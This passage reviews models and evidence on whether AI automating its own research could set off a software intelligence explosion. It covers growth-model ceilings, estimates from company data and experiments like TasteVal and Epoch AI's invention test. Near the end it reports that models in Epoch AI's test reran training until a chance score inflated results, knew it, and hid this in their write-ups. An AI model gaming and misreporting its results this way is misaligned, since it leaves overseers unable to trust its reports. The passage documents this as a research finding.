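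Nobody can observe the ceiling, so Forethought uses human learning as a reference point below it. It estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years of learning, and assumes that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10²⁸. On these figures, the AI would learn 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Forethought uses a range of 100 to a million times to allow for uncertainty.

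The brain's own learning also leaves room for improvement. Forethought lists seven possible gains:

| How learning could be more efficient than a person's | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a network the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
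| Combining the advantages of the most able people | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first gain has the most support. Under a scaling rule for language models, training should use about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable connection. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. Applying the rule to the brain gives a gain of about 4.5 orders of magnitude. This assumes that brains follow a rule found in a very different kind of network, and Forethought acknowledges that they may not.

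Multiplying all the low guesses gives about 4 orders of magnitude beyond human learning, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Forethought considered 14 extremely high and suspected that some gains overlapped, so it cut the top of the range to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match human learning gives the final range of 6 to 16.

These are gains in what a fixed amount of computing can achieve. Gains in reaching the same ability with less computing probably run out sooner. The largest improvement for which Forethought found evidence was of this second kind: the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell a hundredfold over three years. The ceiling estimate is therefore well above any improvement in the historical record, though that record covers a kind of progress that should be harder to extend.

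### How long the acceleration lasts

Progress speeds up until r falls to 1. Since r starts at r₀ and loses r₀/N at each doubling, this takes N(1 − 1/r₀) doublings.

If the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, the number of doublings needed to reach it, N, is 10 × log₂10, or about 33. With r = 1.2, growth accelerates for the first 33 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 5.5 doublings, a 45-fold improvement, and slows over the remaining 27 or so.

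The times follow from a short recurrence. Each doubling takes 2^(λα(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, using the current value of r. Forethought estimates that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to about 11 days. With λα = 0.3, the burst goes like this:

- After six doublings and about two months, progress is at its fastest, but only about 13% faster than at the start.
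- After a year, software has doubled about 22 times and is several million times as efficient.
- After 15 months and 24 doublings, each doubling takes longer than the three months it took before automation.
- The 30th doubling comes after 14 years, and the last one alone would take nearly 1,900 years.

Most of the burst's speed therefore comes from the initial eightfold jump, and acceleration adds very little. The software also never reaches its ceiling in any useful span of time. A higher r changes this completely:

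| Starting r | Doublings before r falls to 1 | Fastest pace, relative to the start | Outcome after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.5 | 1.1 times | About 22 doublings |
| 2.4 | 19 | 4.8 times | Reaches the ceiling after about 9 months |
| 3.6 | 24 | 13 times | Reaches the ceiling after about 3 months |

The ceiling matters much more when r is high. If r starts at 1.2, raising the ceiling from ten to sixteen orders of magnitude increases the first year's progress from about 22 doublings to 28. If r starts at 2.4, the same change increases progress from 33 doublings to about 50.

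These figures treat the ten orders of magnitude as a gain in how much AI labour the chips can run. But Forethought estimated the ceiling in terms of training efficiency, and it counts each doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of labour, because a better-trained AI is also more capable. Counted that way, N is about 66, growth accelerates for 11 doublings, and roughly 30 doublings happen in the first year. Under either count, with r = 1.2, growth accelerates only for the first sixth of the doublings before the ceiling.

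### How far the reactor comparison holds

This burst has the same general form as a TRIGA pulse. The pace of doubling corresponds to the reactor's power, and the number of doublings so far corresponds to the energy released. As software doubles, r falls linearly, just as the prompt excess does as the pulse releases energy. The pace of doubling peaks when r reaches 1, and the reactor's power peaks when the prompt excess reaches zero. In both, a large share of the total doublings or energy comes after the peak.

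An ideal reactor pulse always reaches peak power when it has released half its energy. In the software model, the rate of progress peaks after a share 1 − 1/r of the doublings, where r is the starting value. That share is one sixth if r starts at 1.2 and one half only if r starts at 2. After the peak, the reactor runs on fissions already under way, whereas research with r below 1 still produces new improvements, but more and more slowly.

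A larger prompt excess makes a reactor pulse release more energy, whereas a larger r only brings the software to its ceiling sooner, because Forethought sets the distance to the ceiling separately. A reactor regains its reactivity when it cools, so the operators can fire the same pulse again. A company keeps its better software after a burst, but it can't find the same easy improvements again.

The most serious difference is in the evidence. Engineers can measure how much reactivity a TRIGA loses for each degree of warming, and the simple model using that figure came within about 10% of a real pulse. Nobody has measured how much r falls for each doubling of AI software. Forethought calculated the fall from a guessed ceiling, so the model shows what the guess implies but can't test whether it is right.

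### What the simulations found

To allow for the uncertainty, Forethought drew the four inputs at random from their ranges and ran the model for each draw.

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the results for one year to 60% and 20%. A "year of progress" here includes the effect of growing compute, which Forethought credits with half of recent progress. When the chips are fixed, all the progress has to come from software, so three years of progress require six years of software improvement.

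Two variations of the model gave similar odds of three years of progress in one year. In the first, a company has to train each new AI from scratch and uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten the training. This barely changed the results. In the second, automation arrives gradually over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32% in this version, but Forethought had also raised r and the distance to the ceiling because the simulation started from an earlier point.

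Forethought warns that the exact numbers "are obviously not to be trusted". It is more confident in the broad picture that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as recently, and might be ten times as fast. Progress thirty times as fast would need a ceiling about 30 orders of magnitude away or a completely new approach to AI. The percentages describe how the model behaves across its chosen ranges, so they are only as reliable as those ranges.

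### Could the ceiling be much higher?

Critics have asked why a fundamentally better learning algorithm should be worth at most a factor of 30, when nothing in the argument excludes 300 or three million. The known laws of physics do little to settle this. They set a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, which limits how many operations a chip can do per joule, but not how much useful thinking a program can get out of those operations. The critics also worry that a simulation with precise percentages makes a guess look like a measurement.

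Davidson accepted much of this. He agreed that the figure for better learning algorithms had especially weak support, and that the true uncertainty about the ceiling was wider than the simulation allowed, which should make very large bursts more likely. But he thought the estimate was still informative, because the gap between AI and human learning can be measured at least roughly. r may also already be below 1, in which case a burst would fade early wherever the ceiling was. Even if r starts above 1, he thinks it could easily drop below 1 during ten orders of magnitude of progress, which is more than AI software is known to have made so far.

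He also reran the model with the top of the range six orders of magnitude higher. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, while the chance of ten years rose by about ten percentage points. This fits the calculation above, in which the distance to the ceiling mattered mostly when r was high. So the objection is a good reason to distrust the 20% figure, but it has little effect on the 60% figure, which depends more on r and the size of the initial jump.

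### A proven limit on one algorithm

Researchers no longer have to guess how far one important algorithm can improve. AI models spend much of their computing multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The ordinary method for two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how mathematicians lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.81 in 1969 and to about 2.371 by 2024. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected 2 to be achievable.

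In autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI showed that the exponent could be as low as 9/4. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) then gave an independent proof that explicitly constructs a method with this exponent. In November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier reports that OpenAI formalised this result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

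OpenAI's paper also gives a minimum for every size of table, n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, though the Lean version does not cover this exact figure. For n = 10,000, the minimum is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method taught in school. By this bound, no future discovery can reduce the number of multiplications at this size by more than a factor of 2,000.

The result has little effect on practical computing, as Maier notes, because it concerns how the number of arithmetic operations grows for very large tables. A real chip's running time also depends on additions, on moving numbers in and out of memory, and on fixed overheads that an exponent doesn't measure. The proof also doesn't limit AI software as a whole, because a company could design a model that reaches the same ability with fewer or smaller multiplications. The limit would then apply to a smaller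 task.

The history also shows how unreliable guesses about ceilings can be. The question was precise and experts had worked on it for more than fifty years, but many of them expected the wrong answer. For n = 10,000, the difference between exponents of 2 and 9/4 is a factor of ten. The ceiling on learning efficiency is much more vaguely defined, and a guess about it could be wrong by far more.

### A frontier that can move

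Forethought's model has a single ceiling, but a new discovery might raise it. Burtsev allows for this by treating the ceiling as the limit of one research paradigm, or general approach to building AI. Capability, x, starts at 0, and the paradigm's limit is X = 1. Without feedback, research productivity is proportional to (1 − x/X)², so it falls to a quarter of its starting value at x = 0.5 and to a twenty-fifth at x = 0.8.

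The reproduction number, Burtsev's counterpart of the multiplication factor k, is then a × χ × (X − x)/2, where a is the strength of the feedback from better AI to faster research, χ is the share of the possible benefit that gets into the next generation of AI, and X − x is the distance to the frontier. Burtsev assumes that χ rises from a half towards 1 as AI takes over more of the work. This raises the reproduction number at first, but the shrinking distance to the frontier later lowers it.

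With a = 3, the number starts at 0.75, passes 1 at about x = 0.11, peaks at only 1.06 and drops below 1 again at about x = 0.30. The burst ends well before human-level AI, which Burtsev places at x = 0.5, but research continues from the higher level of capability it reached. The table gives the time to human-level AI and to a much more capable AI at x = 0.8.

| Strength of feedback, a | Years to human-level AI | Years to the higher level | Years between them |
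|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

At a = 0.5, the reproduction number never gets near 1, but the feedback still makes AI reach the higher level 22 years earlier. At a = 15, AI passes both levels within six months of each other while the reproduction number is still above 1. Burtsev chose the 24 years in the first row to match surveys of experts and picked the values of a for illustration, so comparing the rows is more informative than looking at any single date.

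A new architecture or theory could push the frontier outward and restart a burst that had ended. At x = 0.7 and a = 3, moving the frontier from X = 1 to X = 2 would immediately raise the reproduction number from 0.45 to 1.95. AI progress might then come as several bursts separated by slower periods, and a limit on each burst wouldn't by itself limit the total progress. A new paradigm would be like fresh fuel for a reactor, except that it can't be obtained on demand and the burst itself might produce it.

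### Does anything in AI resemble self-disassembly?

A ceiling on software is most like running out of fuel. The nuclear explosions of 1945 ended long before their fuel ran out, because the energy they released drove it apart. For an AI burst to end in a similar way, its own progress would have to stop it.

Cunningham and colleagues describe one possibility, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose that training an AI takes two steps, each using 50 units of compute, and that AI researchers are good at improving only the second. If they reduce the compute for that step tenfold, the total falls from 100 units to 55. A hundredfold reduction brings the total to 50.5, and even an infinite improvement could only halve the original total. At the start, a 1% reduction in the second step's compute lowers the total by 0.5%. After the tenfold improvement, the same percentage reduction lowers it by only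 about 0.09%. The feedback weakens because the step that AI improves now accounts for only a small share of the total compute.

A burst can also end because the part that AI improves has a low ceiling of its own. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a chip. A kernel that already uses 50% of the chip's capacity can at most double in speed. AI will probably help most with tasks like this, where it is easy to check whether a change worked, and less with designing new architectures, where checking may take a large training run. Early gains from AI research could therefore be impressive but a poor guide to how long progress will continue.

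Burtsev's χ, the share of possible benefit that reaches the next AI, is another candidate. He notes that human review, experiments and secure testing may become bottlenecks as AI produces more work. Suppose a company can check 1,000 proposed improvements a week. If its AI proposes 1,250, the company can use 80% of them, but if the AI proposes 2,500, it can use only 40%. A reproduction number that was 2 at 1,250 proposals a week would fall to 1 at 2,500, and below 1 if the AI proposed any more.

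In both cases, the burst's own output weakens the feedback, as the expanding fuel did in a bomb. But the burst doesn't destroy the system that produced it. The company still has its better software, and it can clear the backlog by hiring more reviewers or by building AI that checks work reliably. A growth spurt can likewise resume once AI learns to improve the neglected step. Both cases are therefore closer to the negative feedback in a reactor, which reduces power and leaves the core intact.

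True self-disassembly would need lasting damage to the research process. AI researchers might introduce faulty code faster than anyone noticed it, until the company could no longer trust the systems it used to train and test new models. None of the growth models here includes such damage. Forethought's model also leaves out milder bottlenecks, because it assumes research never pauses for people to understand a new system, test its safety or review the legal risks.

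## Statistical estimates from AI companies and research fields

Whether fixed chips would stop an AI feedback burst depends largely on two numbers in the growth models, σ, which measures how easily AI labour can replace scarce experiments, and r, the returns to research. Economists have tried to estimate both using data from AI companies and research fields. The estimates fall on both sides of the thresholds that determine whether the burst would stop, often because of how the economists measured research.

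### Inferring σ from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu assume that a company tries to get its research done as cheaply as possible. If pay rises relative to the price of computing, the company will use more compute per employee, and the size of the shift shows how easily compute can replace labour. The growth formula with a constant σ then gives:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

Here K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is average pay and p is the price of a unit of compute. If pay rises tenfold relative to the price of compute, a company will use about three times as much compute per employee if σ = 0.5, and a hundred times as much if σ = 2.

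The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts come from a business database, and pay comes from financial statements where these exist and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company had probably been using. They had no record of research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of the compute used to train the company's models, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

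Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and compute per employee rose even faster than the ratio of wages to compute prices. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

### Counting experiments instead of compute

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. This version replaces compute as an input with the number of such experiments the company can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

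The same purchases can suggest that compute and staff are substitutes or that they are complements, depending on how compute is priced. Suppose, as an invented example, that the price of computing falls by three-quarters while the largest training run grows 100-fold and pay doubles. A unit of compute now costs a quarter as much, but an experiment that uses 1% of the largest run's compute costs 25 times as much. If the company spends a growing share of its budget on compute, the price per unit suggests substitutes, because the company is spending more on something that became cheaper relative to staff. The price per experiment suggests complements, because the company is spending more on something that became more expensive, presumably because it can't do without it.

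Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different parts of the data.

| Data used | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as similar in every case, but 0.89 is the only estimate in its column below 1. Its standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could be slightly above 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to exclude a value below 1.

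### Why the choice of input decides the outcome

If compute is the right input and σ is 2.58, AI labour can replace experiments, so a fixed number of chips does not cap the speed of research. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1. If near-frontier experiments are the right input and σ is close to zero, a fixed number of chips limits the number of experiments, and a million extra AI researchers make almost no difference. Whitfill and Wu show that acceleration would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

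The choice of input matters apart from the value of σ. A σ of 0.89 for compute would not necessarily stop the loop, because better software can allow more experiments on a fixed amount of compute, though not more near-frontier ones.

Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the version that uses compute. If that version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ, but it lowered the estimate from 2.58 to about zero.

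This test is weak because of how they constructed the data. They set research compute at one-third of training compute in every year, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out, so the estimate depends only on how staff numbers responded to prices. Staff numbers hardly responded, but a young company may hire as fast as it can find suitable people, whatever σ is.

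Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate for experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio of experiment compute to final training compute changed over the years. The ratio they used, one third, may also be wrong for 2024. Final training runs took an estimated tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year, which implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as those runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, because taking logarithms turns the ratio into part of the constant term, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

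### Calculating r from two growth rates

Economists can estimate r without knowing σ. Suppose software efficiency grows at a steady rate g_A while research effort grows at a steady rate g_R. In the growth equation, the extra effort must then exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λg_R = βg_A. Rearranging gives:

r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied this to the whole US economy. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research inputs grew by 5.15%, so r is about 0.27. A fuller statistical model gave 0.25, which means each doubling of research inputs raised productivity by about 19%. Returns in software seem to be higher. In Tadepalli's comparison of published values, the same researchers' estimate for computer chess is 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12.

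Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central values are 1.26 for computer vision, 1.89 for language models, and somewhere between about 1.2 and 1.9 for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The uncertainty is large, with the 90% interval for reinforcement learning running from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

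Papers are a poor measure of effort because ideas move between fields. Language models use a design feature called residual connections, for example, that came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also estimated r from OpenAI's own growth, expressing each rate as the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so that a tripling counts as 1.1:

- Compute grew at 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85.
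- With a weight of two-thirds on compute, research effort grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15.
- Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r = 1.1/1.15, or 0.96.

The new measure of research effort lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.96. Ho and Whitfill suspect that 0.96 is too low, because OpenAI also benefits from academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than the company.

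None of these values allows for fixed compute. If σ is 1, the two-thirds weight on compute means dividing r by three.

| Estimate | r | r with experimental compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, from papers | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| Language models, from papers | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| Language models, from OpenAI's growth | 0.96 | 0.32 |

All three adjusted values are below 1, so progress would slow after full automation. But the adjustment depends on σ, and would be unnecessary if labour could easily replace experiments.

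### Ten times the speed in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculated how fast AI progress would accelerate if the paper-based values of r lasted and no other bottleneck appeared. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency then makes progress 2^(1.40−1.01), or 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, their estimate for recent progress. After about 8.5 doublings, or roughly a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

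The result depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, β is 0.72 and reaching ten times the speed takes about 23 months instead of 17. With Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for fixed compute, λ is effectively 0.47. Each doubling then takes 46% longer than the one before, and the tenfold speed-up never happens.

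Chan and colleagues say that the historical estimates of r are probably too high for a period of fixed compute, because some of the progress attributed to software may have depended on growing compute. Other errors may make the estimates too low. Most count improvements in initial training but not in later training or tools. They also measure how much compute it takes to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute the finished model uses.

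### Tadepalli's calibration

Tadepalli's October 2026 estimates are the most recent discussed here. Tadepalli expresses the model's efficiency and capability conditions as returns that must both exceed 1.

For efficiency, the return is again a ratio of two growth rates. The number of staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth into an average of about 2.5-fold. The result is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Used alone, the four estimates would give returns from 0.10 to 1.36:

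| What researchers measured | Yearly improvement | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Only those gains in language models that don't depend on scale | 1.1 times | 0.10 |

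Tadepalli gives the estimate in the top row half the weight because the cost of running a model determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. The bottom row is especially relevant to fixed hardware because it comes from a study that attributed nearly all the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023 to changes that help large models more than small ones. If such gains stopped when compute stopped growing, the efficiency condition would fail by a wide margin. But a company with fixed compute could still find changes that help at its existing scale, so 0.10 is probably too pessimistic.

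Tadepalli measures capability by time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of task, in skilled human time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli then fitted a curve to the times people took on METR's tasks to estimate what share of research work a longer horizon would automate. On this curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI could not yet do.

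The capability return is then 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The 60% figure is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and fitting the curve to all tasks longer than one hour would reduce it to about 30%. Chan and colleagues estimate that the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. This faster growth would instead raise the capability return to about 5, but would not change the efficiency return.

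Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times.

| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws in which both conditions hold, which Tadepalli points out is not the probability of an explosion. Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and they don't represent known odds for the true values. That evidence is noisy and comes from past AI development. The calculation also assumes the model is correct, though it leaves out the compute that experiments need. In a related case, Tadepalli includes that compute in research inputs, which then grow at 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. This change alone would lower the central efficiency return to 0.80.

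The simulation better shows which measurement would help most. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### How much each gain in capability helps research

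Cunningham and colleagues looked for evidence that the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. One point on the index is roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The calculation follows a gain in software efficiency once around the loop. Multiplying efficiency by e, or about 2.7, raises the index by about 6.5 points. The calculation sets r to 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if those 6.5 points also multiply research effort by about 2.7, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5).

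One estimate of how much each point has helped productivity compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. At the start of this period, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering work. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point, or about 9%.

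Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey they cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would work out to only 2 to 4% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required staff to become about nine times as productive. Human work is also only one input to research, so total research output probably rose by less than staff productivity.

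These figures are averages over a period in which the benefit was probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The recent return could therefore be above 15% even though the average is 9%. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The 15% threshold is only as reliable as the value of r used to calculate it. One estimate they list puts recent software progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The loop would then pass the test with the staff's own figures, but not with those from the METR survey.

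### Inputs that grew together

Suppose a company's staff, compute and software efficiency have all tripled every year. Its records would look the same whether software progress depended entirely on staff or entirely on compute. If its compute then stopped growing, progress would continue in the first case and stall in the second.

Real records are less extreme, but Erdil and colleagues show that such shared growth still leaves little information for separating λ from β. US productivity and research effort have a correlation of 0.974, so for this purpose the 67 yearly observations are worth only 67 × (1 − 0.974²), or about three, independent ones. The ratio r is easier to estimate, but the speed of an acceleration also depends on λ and β separately, as the tenfold calculation showed. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that research effort, as economists had measured it, had no effect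 on productivity.

AI companies provide even less variation. The four companies that Whitfill and Wu studied all bought much more compute as it became cheaper, and none had a fixed number of chips for long. Adding companies with the same history would make the estimates look more precise but wouldn't show how researchers would adapt to a fixed supply. Reactor operators could avoid this problem by changing only the reactivity from one pulse to the next.

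Ho and Whitfill similarly propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many software improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and compute across teams inside a company, perhaps using AI labour instead of human labour to save money. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

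## Experiments and interviews on AI research with limited compute

Small experiments can hold compute fixed and measure how much different researchers get out of it. This is more direct than using company records, which can't show how well researchers would cope with a fixed stock of chips. Other evidence comes from retraining old and new model designs at several sizes, and from asking AI researchers how a shortage of compute would affect their work.

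### Forty hours on one chip

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and allowed each attempt 40 hours of running time on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. They keep these tasks secret so that future models can't learn the answers, but they published a similar task that isn't among the eight. In that task, the researcher picks 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, aiming to make a small model of fixed design predict text as well as possible.

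The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The model then decides what to try next. This keeps programming skill out of the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for the same job, with the same agent and budget but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted.

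The main score is a ratio of compute. If the best expert used all 40 hours to reach a result that a model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, while GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since.

In the growth formula with labour and experimental compute, doubling this multiplier has the same effect as doubling the chips available for experiments. If the multiplier doubled every three months, after a year it would have the same effect as 16 times as many chips. That would support Davidson's argument that AI researchers could get around a shortage of compute by doing more with each chip-hour.

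The models' final results have improved much more slowly. Measured relative to the expert's, regardless of how long each model took, they have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can come from the same runs because later gains usually take more compute than early ones. Suppose a score rises by 0.1 with each doubling of compute and the expert finishes at 1.0. A model that is 0.1 ahead at every budget matches the expert in half the time but finishes only 10% better. The multiplier therefore measures how quickly a model reaches the expert's result, but the size of a burst depends on how far a model can surpass that result on the same chips.

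### How much thinking can replace experiments

The estimates of σ from company data fell on both sides of 1, so they did not settle whether thought can substitute for experiments. TasteVal includes two small tests of whether it can.

In the first, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. It began writing down predictions in advance and setting conditions for stopping an experiment early. It used its experimental compute about 1.4 times as efficiently as before, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no real effect.

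In the second, models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Guessing that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61, where 1 is the typical change between scores. Random variation in training causes an error of at least 0.21, which better predictions can't remove. The best models' average error is about halfway between the two. If the trend continued, they would close 90% of the gap by late 2030.

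TasteVal's 40-hour chip budget leaves out the chips used to run the AI models themselves. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282. The 40 hours of chip time, at $2.50 an hour, account for at most $100 of that, so at least $182, or nearly two-thirds, went on running the models. In a company with a fixed number of chips, running the models would compete with the experiments for chip time. The expert attempts cost $9,123 each on average, mostly in salary, so replacing experts with AI mainly saves salaries rather than chip time.

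The tasks are also easier to measure than most research because each has a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that score on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks were too few for the drop to be statistically significant. The experiments ran one at a time on one chip, while a large company runs many at once on far more hardware. Results differed so much between tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's score.

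They still applied the trend to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, in which each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to raise research productivity by about 15% for the feedback loop to sustain itself. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points, so each point makes experimental compute go about 15% further (ln 2/4.6). The original calculation left this effect out. With it included, the loop would sustain itself under most of the original assumptions about how much it helps to have better AI researchers, if AI directed all the research and none of the budget went to people.

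This conclusion is fragile. If a third of the budget still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and it would not sustain itself at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending, as they probably did in 2024. The calculation also assumes that skill on one-chip tasks carries over at the same rate to research on the largest models.

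### Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method

TasteVal mostly rewards good use of known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' official entries, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The experts did not invent one either, and 72% of their entries combined existing components. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found that newer models differed greatly in how they chose experiments and read noisy results, but that none of its runs produced a fundamentally new method.

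Epoch AI directly tested whether AI models could invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time for the task, 75 times TasteVal's budget. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither AI had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

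On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier techniques. It also slowed training considerably. With equal training time, and without the parts that broke the task's rules, it achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models wasted some of their compute. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Their write-ups hid most of this rerunning, so people had to check everything. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed a milder weakness of the same kind in Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that.

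The results of TasteVal and Epoch AI's test can both be right because the tests set different problems. TasteVal supplies the goal and a reliable score, and an efficient search through known methods is enough to beat an expert. In Epoch AI's test, the main difficulty is finding a method that the model has never read about. Epoch AI also measures the models against SDPO, which came from a human project that had already succeeded. Many projects fail, so an ordinary human team with 3,000 hours of chip time might have fallen short of SDPO too. Epoch AI has so far compared the models with only this one invention, and the percentages could be very different for another.

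Fable 5.1 took part in both tests, so the age of the models can't be the whole explanation. On TasteVal it was about 1.7 times as efficient as the best expert, although the interval includes 1. It had probably memorised details of the SDPO paper, but in Epoch AI's test it gave up on the method after several failed experiments. GPT-6 Astra, which also knew of SDPO, built on part of it and got the best score, but still did not match the original. These models found it hard to carry out an unfamiliar idea even when they didn't have to come up with it.

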